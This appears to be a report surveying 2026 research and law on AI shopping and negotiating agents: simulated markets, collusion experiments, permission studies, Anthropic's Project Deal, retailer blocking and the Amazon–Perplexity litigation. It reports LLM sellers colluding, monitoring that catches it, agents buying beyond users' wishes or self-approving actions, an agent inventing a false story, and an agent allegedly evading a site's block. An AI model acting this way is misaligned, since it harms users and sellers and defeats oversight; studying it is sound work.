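Zhu and Chang found this problem in their own hotel-booking simulation, where much of the benefit of two platform rules disappeared once every seller used the same offer form. Some gain remained with their largest model. The four guests who improved most gained an average of 229 welfare units, but each figure compared a single conversation under the rules with a single conversation without them. When Zhu and Chang ran each conversation three more times, the average fell to 38, with a 95 percent interval from −34 to 109. The largest of many noisy results usually shrink when repeated.

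The simulated sellers may also have differed from the profit-seeking sellers the rules were meant to restrain. When told more strongly to pursue profit, they asked more questions about what guests could pay, but their average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8 units. This check used only three guest profiles, so it shows little about such instructions in general.

Zhu and Chang also replaced the language model with two simple programs. One always made the most profitable offer. Even without the rules, it sold each guest the package that created the most value, and it kept the whole gain. The rules gave guests 44.0 units more on average, but the seller lost 68.5, so total welfare fell by 24.5. The other program forced guests to buy extras that cost more to provide than they were worth. Guests again gained 44.0 from the rules, but the seller lost only 25.3, so total welfare rose by 18.7. Measuring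 only the guests' gains would not have distinguished the two cases. Money can also shift between customers. When a tool set the fees in Huang and Xiao's rental market, renters with agents paid more and those without paid less.

Zhu and Chang therefore propose four checks before anyone concludes that a rule had an effect. The sellers must respond to their incentives, only the rule may differ between the groups, the effect must persist across repeated runs, and researchers must count the gains and losses on both sides.

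### Matching agents centrally

In some markets, prices are fixed and the only thing left to decide is who gets what. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, compared agents that negotiate matches themselves with agents that submit rankings to a central procedure. The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance, in which one side applies in order of preference and the other provisionally keeps its best applicant so far.

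Suppose three travellers want cars from three private owners on a site with standard daily rates. Each owner also ranks the travellers.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | SUV | Hatchback | Van |
| Ben | Hatchback | SUV | Van |
| Cara | Hatchback | SUV | Van |
| Hatchback's owner | Ana | Cara | Ben |
| SUV's owner | Ben | Ana | Cara |
| Van's owner | Ana | Ben | Cara |

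1. Ana applies for the SUV, and Ben and Cara apply for the hatchback. The hatchback's owner keeps Cara and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies for the SUV. Its owner prefers him to Ana and rejects her.
3. Ana applies for the hatchback. Its owner prefers her to Cara and rejects Cara.
4. Cara applies for the SUV, but its owner keeps Ben. She then applies for the van and gets it.

The result is stable, meaning that no traveller and owner would both rather deal with each other than with their current matches. It is not the best result for the travellers, because Ana and Ben would both like to swap cars. But if they did, the hatchback's owner would prefer Cara to Ben, and Cara would prefer the hatchback to her van, so those two would have a reason to cancel and deal directly.

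An adjusted version of the procedure allows that risk. Cara's application for the hatchback made Ben lose it, but she did not get it either, so the adjusted version removes that application and starts again. Ana then gets the SUV, Ben gets the hatchback and Cara still gets the van.

Under ordinary deferred acceptance, a traveller can never do better by misreporting her ranking. Misreporting can help under an older procedure, once used by Boston's schools, in which every acceptance is final. With a truthful ranking, Ben would lose the hatchback to Cara, find the SUV already taken and end up with the van. If he falsely ranked the SUV first, he would get it.

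Hoshino and colleagues put five agents on each side and described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nurseries. They ran 100 trials of each combination of description, preferences and model, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. Agents that negotiated in randomly assigned pairs never reached a stable match in more than 60 percent of trials. When the applying side could choose whom to talk to, the rate varied widely and reached 99 or 100 percent in three settings.

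Agents also gave their true rankings more often than people did. In the two sets of preferences that allow a direct comparison, agents did so 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance and 87 percent under the adjusted version, compared with about 55 and 70 percent for people in an earlier experiment. However, some agents named the procedure and its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither. They may have been recalling textbook material, which would not help them with a marketplace's newly invented rules.

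Honesty also depended on more than incentives. Agents often misreported their preferences under the Boston procedure, and misreporting often got them a better match. But under another procedure, where honesty is the best policy, Gemini typically reported honestly only 70 to 90 percent of the time. The description of the market also mattered. Matches were efficient for the applying side in 60 percent of trials in the job market and 67 percent in the school and nursery markets, although the problems were formally identical.

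A marketplace that adopts deferred acceptance also decides which side gains, because the procedure picks the stable match that is best for the side that applies and worst for the other. In a one-to-one market, a stable match also leaves no group larger than a pair whose members could all do better by trading among themselves. The travellers could still refuse together to pay the site's daily rate, which the procedure doesn't set.

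### A mediator that completes the trade

Agents that agree on a trade may still cheat when it is time to deliver. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) tested seven remedies in a barter market with 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents. Each agent could make only one of three goods. Making a unit lowered its payoff by 1, and consuming a unit of either of the other two goods raised it by 3. An agent that made two units and swapped them for two it could consume would therefore gain 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. It could also take its partner's goods and deliver nothing.

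Ng and Shen tested each remedy for 200 rounds. From round 51, they added programs that always cheated, starting with 4 and reaching 16 by round 151.

| Rule added to free communication | How it works | Total gain per honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes the swap if both sides hand it over | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents drop cheats and request new partners | 1,352 |
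| Monitoring | An automatic regulator warns, fines and suspends | 1,288 |
| None | Agents only exchange messages | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks a signed contract pays 6 | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees each agent's score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Filing costs 1, and a guilty agent pays 5 | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 to cost another agent 3 | 685 |

Mediation was free and took a single action, and agents used it for 58 percent of their trades. Gains with mediation were 13 percent higher than with messages alone before the cheats arrived, and 44 percent higher in the last 50 rounds. Contracts required several steps. Agents rejected many of them or let them lapse, and broke 21 percent of those that came due. Agents completed only 2,717 trades in the market with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only exchange messages. The mediated market produced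 larger gains than the messages-only market with fewer trades, 8,330 in total.

Ng and Shen ran each rule only once, so the ranking fails the check for repeated runs. In a further test, they replaced the cheating programs with language models instructed to sabotage the mediated market, and tried six versions of the instructions. The most harmful version cut honest agents' gains by 13 percent, while the first version raised them by 14 percent. Ng and Shen suggest that the first saboteurs were so clumsy that they merely provided extra trade. But if single runs can differ this much by chance, the 15 percent gap between mediation and choice of partners may mean little. The poor result for private punishment, 43 percent below messages alone, is harder to attribute to chance.

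Mediation is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive. It could protect buyers from agents that promise one item to several people, as the agents in *BazaarBench* did. Buyers could still pay a high price, because the mediator carries out whatever terms the two sides have agreed.

### A written ban and an enforced one

Fines reduced collusion much more than instructions did in an experiment reported in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). Two sellers repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each dominated one good.

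The experiment replicates one by Lin and colleagues, in which two sellers have an incentive to divide the market. Each good's price is $100 minus half the total quantity of that good produced. One seller can make the first good for $40 per unit and the second for $50, and the other seller has the opposite costs. If each chooses its best quantities independently, both goods sell for $63.33 and each seller earns about $1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper good, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800, a gain of $356.

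Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three arrangements, with 90 runs each. In the first, the sellers had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. The third added a "governance graph", a public rulebook that lists the states a seller can be in and what moves it from one to another. A program that did not use a language model checked for signs of collusion, such as simultaneous changes in output or one seller dominating a good. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Sellers could earn back their good standing.

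Such penalties deter collusion if the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size at least equals the gain. In the example, a 35 percent fine on $1,800 is $630, so the chance of a fine must be at least 56 percent per round. With a 100 percent fine, a 20 percent chance is enough.

| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
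| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Score with two GPT-5 Mini sellers | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Score with two Grok-4 Fast sellers | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |

The written ban had no reliable effect overall, and the GPT-5 Mini sellers colluded more with it than without it. Monitoring and fines lowered the score in all six combinations of models. Of the 90 runs, 81 involved at least one enforcement action, and the program issued 427 fines in total, so the sellers did not simply obey from the start.

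The size of the improvement is less certain. The program monitored concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion, so sellers may have learned to produce a little of each good without lowering prices much. Their total profit fell by 16 percent, but the fines probably account for part of that. The monitored sellers also received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, while the written ban never changed, so by Zhu and Chang's standard the groups differed in more than the penalty. A cleaner test would send the same notices with the fines set to zero.

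Lee and Park (2026) conclude in *Faithful yet Collusive* that reading agents' stated reasoning has not been enough to identify collusion, so this kind of monitoring relies on what agents do.

### What an agent may do without asking

Market rules do not determine what a particular agent may do for its user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Most offered a choice between frequent approval requests and automatic review that users could barely see or control. Claude's chatbot sometimes approved an action itself under a setting labelled "Needs approval", and ChatGPT's agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser. Michael and Roesner also surveyed 21 research systems and found that only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

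Standing rules might avoid both constant approval requests and hidden review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested them with 113 people who had no professional software background. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

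The standing rules gave the weakest protection. Under them, 148 of 245 unrequested actions went ahead, a rate 20.1 percentage points higher than with approval of each action and 14.5 points higher than with automatic review. People approved 133 of these 148 actions themselves, having set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask". The rules cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them. The three designs differed in several ways, so the study cannot show why people with standing rules approved more.

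This is discouraging for joint refusals, which require principals to decide in advance that their agents will turn down a good offer. A traveller who chooses "ask" will instead make that decision alone, when a car is available and time is short.

An agent could instead use examples to learn when its principal wants to be consulted. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) gave 15 people a total of 270 descriptions of clothing and hotel purchases. The participants played the customer and chose between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". The researchers usually started from a purchase with nothing wrong and changed one thing, for instance by removing product information or making the sale final.

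The 16 models that Shimizu and colleagues tested often went further than these people would have allowed. Some bought even after recording that information was missing. When the only change was a new, unrated seller, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, while the models that bought most often did so at least 93 percent of the time. The instructions contributed to this by describing the purchase as delegated and saying that the customer did not want unnecessary interruptions. When the instructions asked only for a suggestion, the models made a recommendation and did not buy.

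A simple program that learned from 30 to 40 of a person's answers scored a median of 0.79 out of 1 at predicting that person's other answers. It did better than 80 combinations of instructions and models, even when the researchers picked the best one for each person. But scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.93, and what the program learned in one domain did not carry over to the other. The people were playing a role and had no money at stake.

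### Proof between two agents

An agent that stays within its mandate may still face one it has no reason to trust. Xie's model separates two things a selling agent could prove. In the earlier example, both agents apply the same 20 percent rule, but to different estimates. The rental company's agent estimates $420 and so asks for $336, while the traveller's agent estimates $380 and so will pay at most $304.

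The agents might save this deal by sharing the evidence behind their estimates. If they then agreed on an estimate of $400, both rules would give a price of $320. Proof that the company's agent followed its rule would not help, because the rule does produce $336. Such proof would be useful if the traveller's agent were willing to accept the price but suspected that the company had ignored its own limits.

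Evidence can also work against the buyer, because proving where an estimate came from doesn't make it correct. If the company's data convinced her agent that the car was worth $420 to her, the agent would pay the full $336, and she would lose out if the original estimate of $380 was right.

Xie's model also shows why sellers may provide the wrong amount of proof. A seller adds proof until the cost of adding more equals the extra profit it would bring. It ignores the benefits to buyers, who would spend less on checking prices and refuse fewer honest offers, so it may provide too little. If the proof mainly persuades buyers to accept higher prices, the seller may provide too much. Reputation can partly replace proof when a buyer and seller deal repeatedly. If a buying agent remembers excessive quotes, including those it refused, a seller that values future sales has a reason not to overcharge,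 unless it can return under a new identity.

Buyers could make a refusal believable by proving the limit behind it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already keeps a signed record of what a customer has authorised, separate from the payment. A traveller's agent could use such a record to prove her price limit. However, Xie assumes that principals cannot easily override a mandate once their agents have received their information, so the traveller would also have to make her limit hard to change.

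Michael and Roesner want people to be able to change their agents' permissions at any time. This protects people from a bad mandate, but it makes an agent's refusal to pay more less convincing, because its user could still raise the limit. A lock that stops the traveller from raising her limit but lets her lower it or cancel would reduce this conflict.

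## Evidence from real transactions

Nobody in the simulated markets owned the goods or had to live with a bad purchase. There is much less evidence from real trades, in which people handed over belongings or paid a shop. One company has run a small market of this kind among its own employees. Most of the other evidence from 2026 is about whether shops allow buying agents in the first place.

### A week of trading among colleagues

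Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the AI company ran with 69 employee volunteers in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Anthropic's model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a $100 budget, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold.

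The agents traded for a week on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal in ordinary language. They had a full executing mandate, so their owners could not step in or approve a deal.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and the participants didn't know which until they completed a survey.

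In the real market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. People then brought in the goods and exchanged them. In the survey, 46 percent of respondents said they would pay for a service like this.

Some of the agents' mistakes would have been hard to find in a simulation. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which suggests that it knew his taste well but not what he owned. Another agent, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, made up a story about moving into a new home. This did no harm, but a false detail about the condition of a bicycle could have.

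### What the stronger model was worth

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about a fifth of the $12 median price. In the most striking case, the same person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

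These advantages nearly cancel out when both sides use the better model. The table applies the two estimates to an item that would sell for $20 if both sides used Haiku.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | $20.00 | $17.55 |
| Opus seller | $22.68 | $20.23 |

Each side gains by upgrading, whatever the other does, but if both upgrade, the price ends up almost where it started. If the better model costs money, both could be worse off, as in the earlier example where every renter pays for an agent that avoids a fee. The extra deals may be a benefit, because a trade that would not have happened otherwise can help both sides. But Opus agents may have won some of those deals from Haiku agents.

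Despite the project's title, no goods changed hands in the two mixed markets used to compare models, which weakens the comparison. The results are probably still informative, because participants did not know this when they instructed their agents, and the agents negotiated the same way in all four markets. Anthropic also warns that the price gaps may be overstated if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities.

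Comparing average prices without accounting for which items people traded would be misleading. Opus sellers charged Haiku buyers $24.18 on average and Opus buyers $18.63. This $5.55 difference is more than twice the $2.45 estimated for the same item, presumably because the two groups bought different things.

### Worse deals that seemed fair

Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not seem to notice their disadvantage. However, if the two ends of the scale stand for the buyer and the seller, the averages could hide unfairness, because deals that unfairly favored Opus sellers would offset deals that unfairly favored Opus buyers.

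Participants also ranked everything their agents had bought and sold in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku result. Coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. The survey therefore does not establish a preference for Opus, but a test this small could easily miss a real preference of that size (61 percent). People were also comparing different sets of belongings, and getting the right snowboard may matter more than saving $2.45 on it. Customers in an ordinary market would find the gap even harder to notice, since they would never see what another agent would have done for them.

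Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on the chance of a sale or on the price a buyer paid. Sellers who gave such instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with, and no significant advantage remained after Anthropic accounted for this. In Liang and Xu's laboratory negotiations, by contrast, the patience written into the prompt largely determined how agents divided the surplus. Anthropic also notes a tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

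The two kinds of test differ in how the agents' styles were set, as well as in the goods. Liang and Xu set each agent's patience, while the volunteers chose their own style and Claude judged from the interviews who had asked for aggression. People who asked for aggression may have differed from the others in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise, so the result doesn't show that a firm price limit or an instruction to walk away would be useless.

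The setting of Project Deal was unusually friendly. One volunteer told Claude that it was important to come across as nice because the other traders were colleagues. Everyone worked for an AI company, had chosen to take part and had received $100 to spend, and every agent ran on a model from the same company. No professional seller was trying to exploit the buying agents. A rental company, by contrast, could tune its selling agent over thousands of negotiations, which might make the gap between strong and weak buying agents much larger. Project Deal is good evidence that agents can complete small trades between willing people, but it is limited evidence about prices in a commercial market.

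### Households that switched energy supplier together

The belongings in Project Deal were one-off items, so no seller faced a group of buyers who wanted the same product. But people have bought in groups without AI. In 2018 Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, ran a trial with about 50,000 households that had been on one large supplier's default tariff for years. A price-comparison company negotiated an exclusive tariff for them. Each household then received a letter estimating how much it would save, and could switch without looking up the details of its current tariff.

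About 22 percent of these households switched, compared with less than 3 percent of a control group that received no letters. Those who switched saved about £300 a year on average.

The comparison company did much of what a common operator could do for the users of buying agents. It found the deal, and members joined through a single series of letters. But households risked far less than they would in a concerted refusal. The company settled the tariff before anyone had to decide, so no household gave up a good offer in the hope of a better one, and none went without power. The trial was closer to Dana's buyer groups, in which sellers compete for a block of customers.

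Agents could probably get more people to take part. Even with about £300 at stake and a letter that left them little to do, more than three-quarters of the households did not switch. An agent authorised to switch for a household could do so as soon as a better tariff appeared. If suppliers expected to win most of a group instead of a fifth of it, they would have more reason to offer a low price.

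The trial also shows that a group of this size puts little pressure on the old supplier. The letters led about 20 more households in every 100 to switch. By the formula from the example with 100 buyers, losing that many would justify cutting the price by at most a fifth of the supplier's profit per household, if everyone had to get the same price. Households that did nothing would therefore have little reason to expect a discount.

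Ofgem could make energy suppliers cooperate with the trial because it regulates them. A private operator of a shopping agent lacks that power and usually has to rely on shops that are free to turn its agent away.

### Which agents can pay, and where

By late 2026, several companies offered agents that could make purchases for consumers. Meta's Muse assistant, launched in September, can complete purchases when its user authorises them (Maruccia, 2026, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*). The assistant in Perplexity's Comet web browser can shop on websites. Amazon's Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy from other retailers' sites for Amazon's customers.

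Shops have responded in very different ways. The table draws on PYMNTS for QVC, Tapestry, Walmart and Amazon; on Semafor's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) for Shopify, whose software runs many merchants' online shops; and on Practical Ecommerce's *Why Marketplaces Block AI Shopping Agents* for eBay.

| Company | Treatment of outside agents |
|---|---|
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
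| Shopify | Admits Muse |
| Tapestry | Sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents off its own checkout |
| Walmart | Lets shoppers pick items in Google's Gemini, then its own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket |
| eBay | Is moving to stop independent agents from completing purchases |
| Amazon | Blocks outside agents while building its own |

These policies can change quickly. Before Shopify welcomed Muse, technology experts had found code on its merchants' sites meant to block agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon, Shopify Seen Using Code To Block AI Agents*. Retailers may be wary even of AI companies they work with. In March 2026, Target warned customers about purchases through its upcoming partnership with Gemini, according to Glossy's *As AI shopping agents proliferate, both retailers and consumers have concerns*.

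Finding out which agents can pay is easier than finding out how much they buy. Cheq, a company that sells technology for verifying shopping agents, counted a hundredfold rise in visits by agents during a 45-day period after the release of Muse and similar products. *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (Angelo, 2026) reports this figure but still describes the agents' share as small. A rise that large can start from a very low level. For example, if agents had made one visit in 100,000, their share would have risen to only one in 1,000. Many of those visits may also have ended without a purchase.

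Figures on shoppers are only a little more helpful. PYMNTS estimates that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, and that 59.7 percent of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's own website. Most of these shoppers probably used AI only for advice, since Amazon blocks outside agents. Neither estimate gives the share of retail sales that agents complete, which is needed to judge whether agents can already affect prices.

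### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The longest dispute over access began before Comet's release in 2025, when Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and its complaint alleges that Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded the barrier within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued in November. Its main objection was that Comet did not identify itself as an agent, because doing so would have made Comet easy to block.

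When a user asks Comet's assistant for help on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The shopping bot Jango used the same approach in the 1990s.

On 9 March 2026, a federal district judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. The order required Perplexity to stop using Comet to buy from Amazon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The judge thought Amazon would probably win under the main federal anti-hacking law and a similar California law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended the order while it considered an appeal.

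On 4 August, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The hacking law is mainly criminal, so courts interpret its ambiguous terms narrowly. Amazon's interpretation could also have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity access its computers.

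The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and that Amazon could lose customers' goodwill as a result. The judges were not convinced that customers who had chosen to use the assistant would blame Amazon for the assistant's mistakes. They added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice.

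The ruling covers only the meaning of "access" in the two hacking laws, on the facts the court had, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then changed course, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law than on hacking law, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. This could matter because the panel had left open whether different facts about Perplexity's control of the assistant would change its answer.

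### When the seller refuses first

The August ruling did not oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon had asked to be removed from Muse, and Meta had declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Muse, and Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent was breaching the conditions they had accepted. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency.

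Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that passwords go into secure storage and that Muse can use them without seeing them. These statements are partly compatible, because a system can store a password without exposing it to its language model.

Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. It made $68 billion from advertising last year, around a tenth of its revenue, according to Maruccia. Many shoppers start their product searches on Amazon, and EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* points out that agents could become the starting point instead. Companies that pay for a "Sponsored" tag gain little from an agent that goes straight to the best product.

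Amazon lets retailers opt out of its own agent, Buy for Me, at any time, and it wants the same choice from Meta. But some retailers told The Information that they believed Amazon had used bots to copy their listings, sometimes with out-of-date details.

Blocking is a refusal by the seller, and it weakens a refusal by buyers because the operator can no longer offer the seller anything in return for a lower price. In the example with 100 buyers, suppose one operator serves 90 of them and tells its agents to refuse the $10 price. If all 90 stay away, the seller makes a profit of $60 at $10 and $200 at $6, so it should cut the price. Now suppose the seller blocks the agents and some of the 90 visit the shop themselves. Once 24 of them do, the seller has 34 customers at $10 and makes a profit of $204, so it does better by keeping the price high.

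A shop therefore loses least by blocking agents if people will visit it anyway. Amazon's large share of AI-assisted purchases suggests that it is in this position, while a small rental company that blocked a popular agent might disappear from the lists the agent shows its users. A blocked agent can still recommend a rival, so its operator keeps some power to move customers elsewhere, but the agent can no longer check the shop's prices directly or buy as soon as they fall.

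Partial access can also weaken a buying agent. When Gemini hands a basket over to Walmart's Sparky, the seller's own agent handles the last step. If Sparky suggests an extra or a more expensive substitute, the shopper may have to refuse it herself.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves could help buyers as well as sellers. A seller that can't recognise agents can't distinguish their joint refusal from an ordinary drop in sales, so it may not respond. But identification could also let sellers quote agents a different price, which eliminated the gain from having an agent in the hidden-fee example.

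## Contract law and competition law

The August ruling in Amazon's case against Perplexity was about who was using Amazon's computers. Shoppers may care more about who pays when an assistant buys the wrong thing, which is a question of contract law. Competition law governs whether many assistants may jointly refuse to buy from the same seller. Courts have decided few cases about buying agents in either field, so lawyers mostly reason from older cases.

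### When an agent's purchase binds its user

In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software is neither, so courts usually treat its actions as the actions of whoever uses it. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two programs can form a contract even if nobody has looked at the terms. Sellers are responsible for their software too. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

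The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, drafted by the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL), is a standard text for countries to enact. The General Assembly passed a resolution on it on 4 December 2024. A United Nations explanation of the text notes that automation can create a "disconnect" between people and their contracts, and that it may be hard to trace an AI system's output to what any party wanted. Under article 7, the parties can agree in advance how to attribute a system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Under article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that party knew or should have known that the user didn't expect it.

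Suppose the traveller tells her agent to pay no more than $400 and it books a car for $430. The rental company cannot know her limit, so she probably owes it $430. If the agent instead books 40 cars for the same week in her name, the company should realise something has gone wrong, and under article 8 it could not hold her to the contract.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, and the exchange cancelled the trades. The court considered what the program's author had known or believed when he wrote it. Because he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, the court held that the trades were valid and the exchange was liable for cancelling them.

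That approach suited a program that always gives the same output for the same input. A language model's output may vary even when the input is the same, and the people who trained it know nothing about a particular sale. The UNCITRAL definition of an automated system covers both kinds of program, but a court would still have to decide whose knowledge counts when two language models agree on an absurd price.

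### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Even if the purchase binds the traveller, she may be able to undo it or recover the loss from someone else. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act sometimes lets people cancel a transaction if they made an error while dealing with a seller's program, for instance if the program gave them no chance to correct it. But this protects people who make the error themselves, and here the traveller's agent made it.

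In the UK and the EU, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right would usually let someone return a battery that an agent had bought from the wrong shop, but it doesn't cover a car rental for fixed dates. According to Van Loo's *Consumer Agents* (2026), US credit card law requires a card company to investigate when a customer disputes a charge for, say, defective goods, and the company may withhold the merchant's payment in the meantime. However, a rental car that works but costs $30 too much wouldn't count as defective.

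The traveller's remaining option is a claim against the operator. She has a good claim for the extra $30 if the agent ignored a limit she had set, but a much weaker one if it booked a car within her limit from a lot forty minutes from the terminal and she had never mentioned distance. In the UK, a company that provides a paid service must use reasonable care and skill, and its terms can't remove that duty. Few people will sue over $30, though, so regulators matter more than courts here.

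The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both consumer and competition law. Under its guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a company is responsible for its AI agent's actions in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed the agent. Breaking consumer law can cost the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) discusses the example of an agent that manages a household's shopping and finances, and suggests mandatory confirmation for high-risk actions, thorough records, and clear liability if the agent acts outside the customer's instructions.

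Asking people to confirm an agent's actions may protect them less than it seems to. In Yan's experiment, participants approved most of the unrequested actions that went ahead under their own standing rules. An operator that can show the customer tapped "approve" may also find it easier to argue that the mistake was the customer's.

Businesses that trade with one another can settle these points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this purpose, although the European Law Institute has not yet adopted them. A consumer usually has to accept the operator's terms as they are.

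### Whom the operator has to serve

A human agent such as a lawyer owes a duty of loyalty, which rules out taking a secret commission from the other side. Whether the operator of an AI agent owes its users the same duty is less clear. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as advertisers and model providers, whose interests can shape what an agent does without the user noticing, making it a "double agent". They expect people who use a standard commercial product to be more exposed to this than those with the skill and data to build their own. They also note that users trust a better agent more, which leaves them more vulnerable if it later acts against their interests.

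In 2025, the UK Supreme Court considered a similar conflict of interest, in which car dealers arranged loans for their customers and took commissions from the lenders. It held that the dealers owed the customers no duty of loyalty, because everyone understood that they were there to sell cars. One customer still won because his loan was unfair. The undisclosed commission on it was 55 percent of the total charge for credit. By the court's reasoning on loyalty, a shop's own AI assistant probably owes shoppers no such duty. A company that sells only an assistant and promises to act for its users is closer to a lawyer or a broker.

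The traveller may pay less if the operator owes her loyalty than if it only has to disclose its links with sellers. Suppose two equally good cars cost $290 and $300, and the company offering the $300 car pays the operator a $30 commission. Under a disclosure rule, the operator can recommend the $300 car if it labels the link. A duty of loyalty would require it to recommend the $290 car unless she knowingly agrees otherwise.

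UK consumer law already requires a good deal of disclosure. In one example, the CMA expects a company that uses an agent to find the cheapest deals to say how much of the market it has searched, how it ranks the results and what links it has with suppliers. The European Law Institute, which drafts model laws, has written rules for digital assistants in consumer contracts, which its members adopted on 15 April 2025 (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). The project's interim report started from the principle that an assistant's acts count as the consumer's own. It balanced this with other principles, including that consumers should be able to adjust how the assistant makes decisions and should be told about possible conflicts of interest.

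Van Loo would go further for some agents and impose a fiduciary duty, the strict loyalty that trustees owe. Traditional US consumer law holds someone who helps consumers to the same standard as someone who sells to them. He traces this to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened unions for workers and imposed heightened duties on investment advisers, but paid no attention to who might help consumers.

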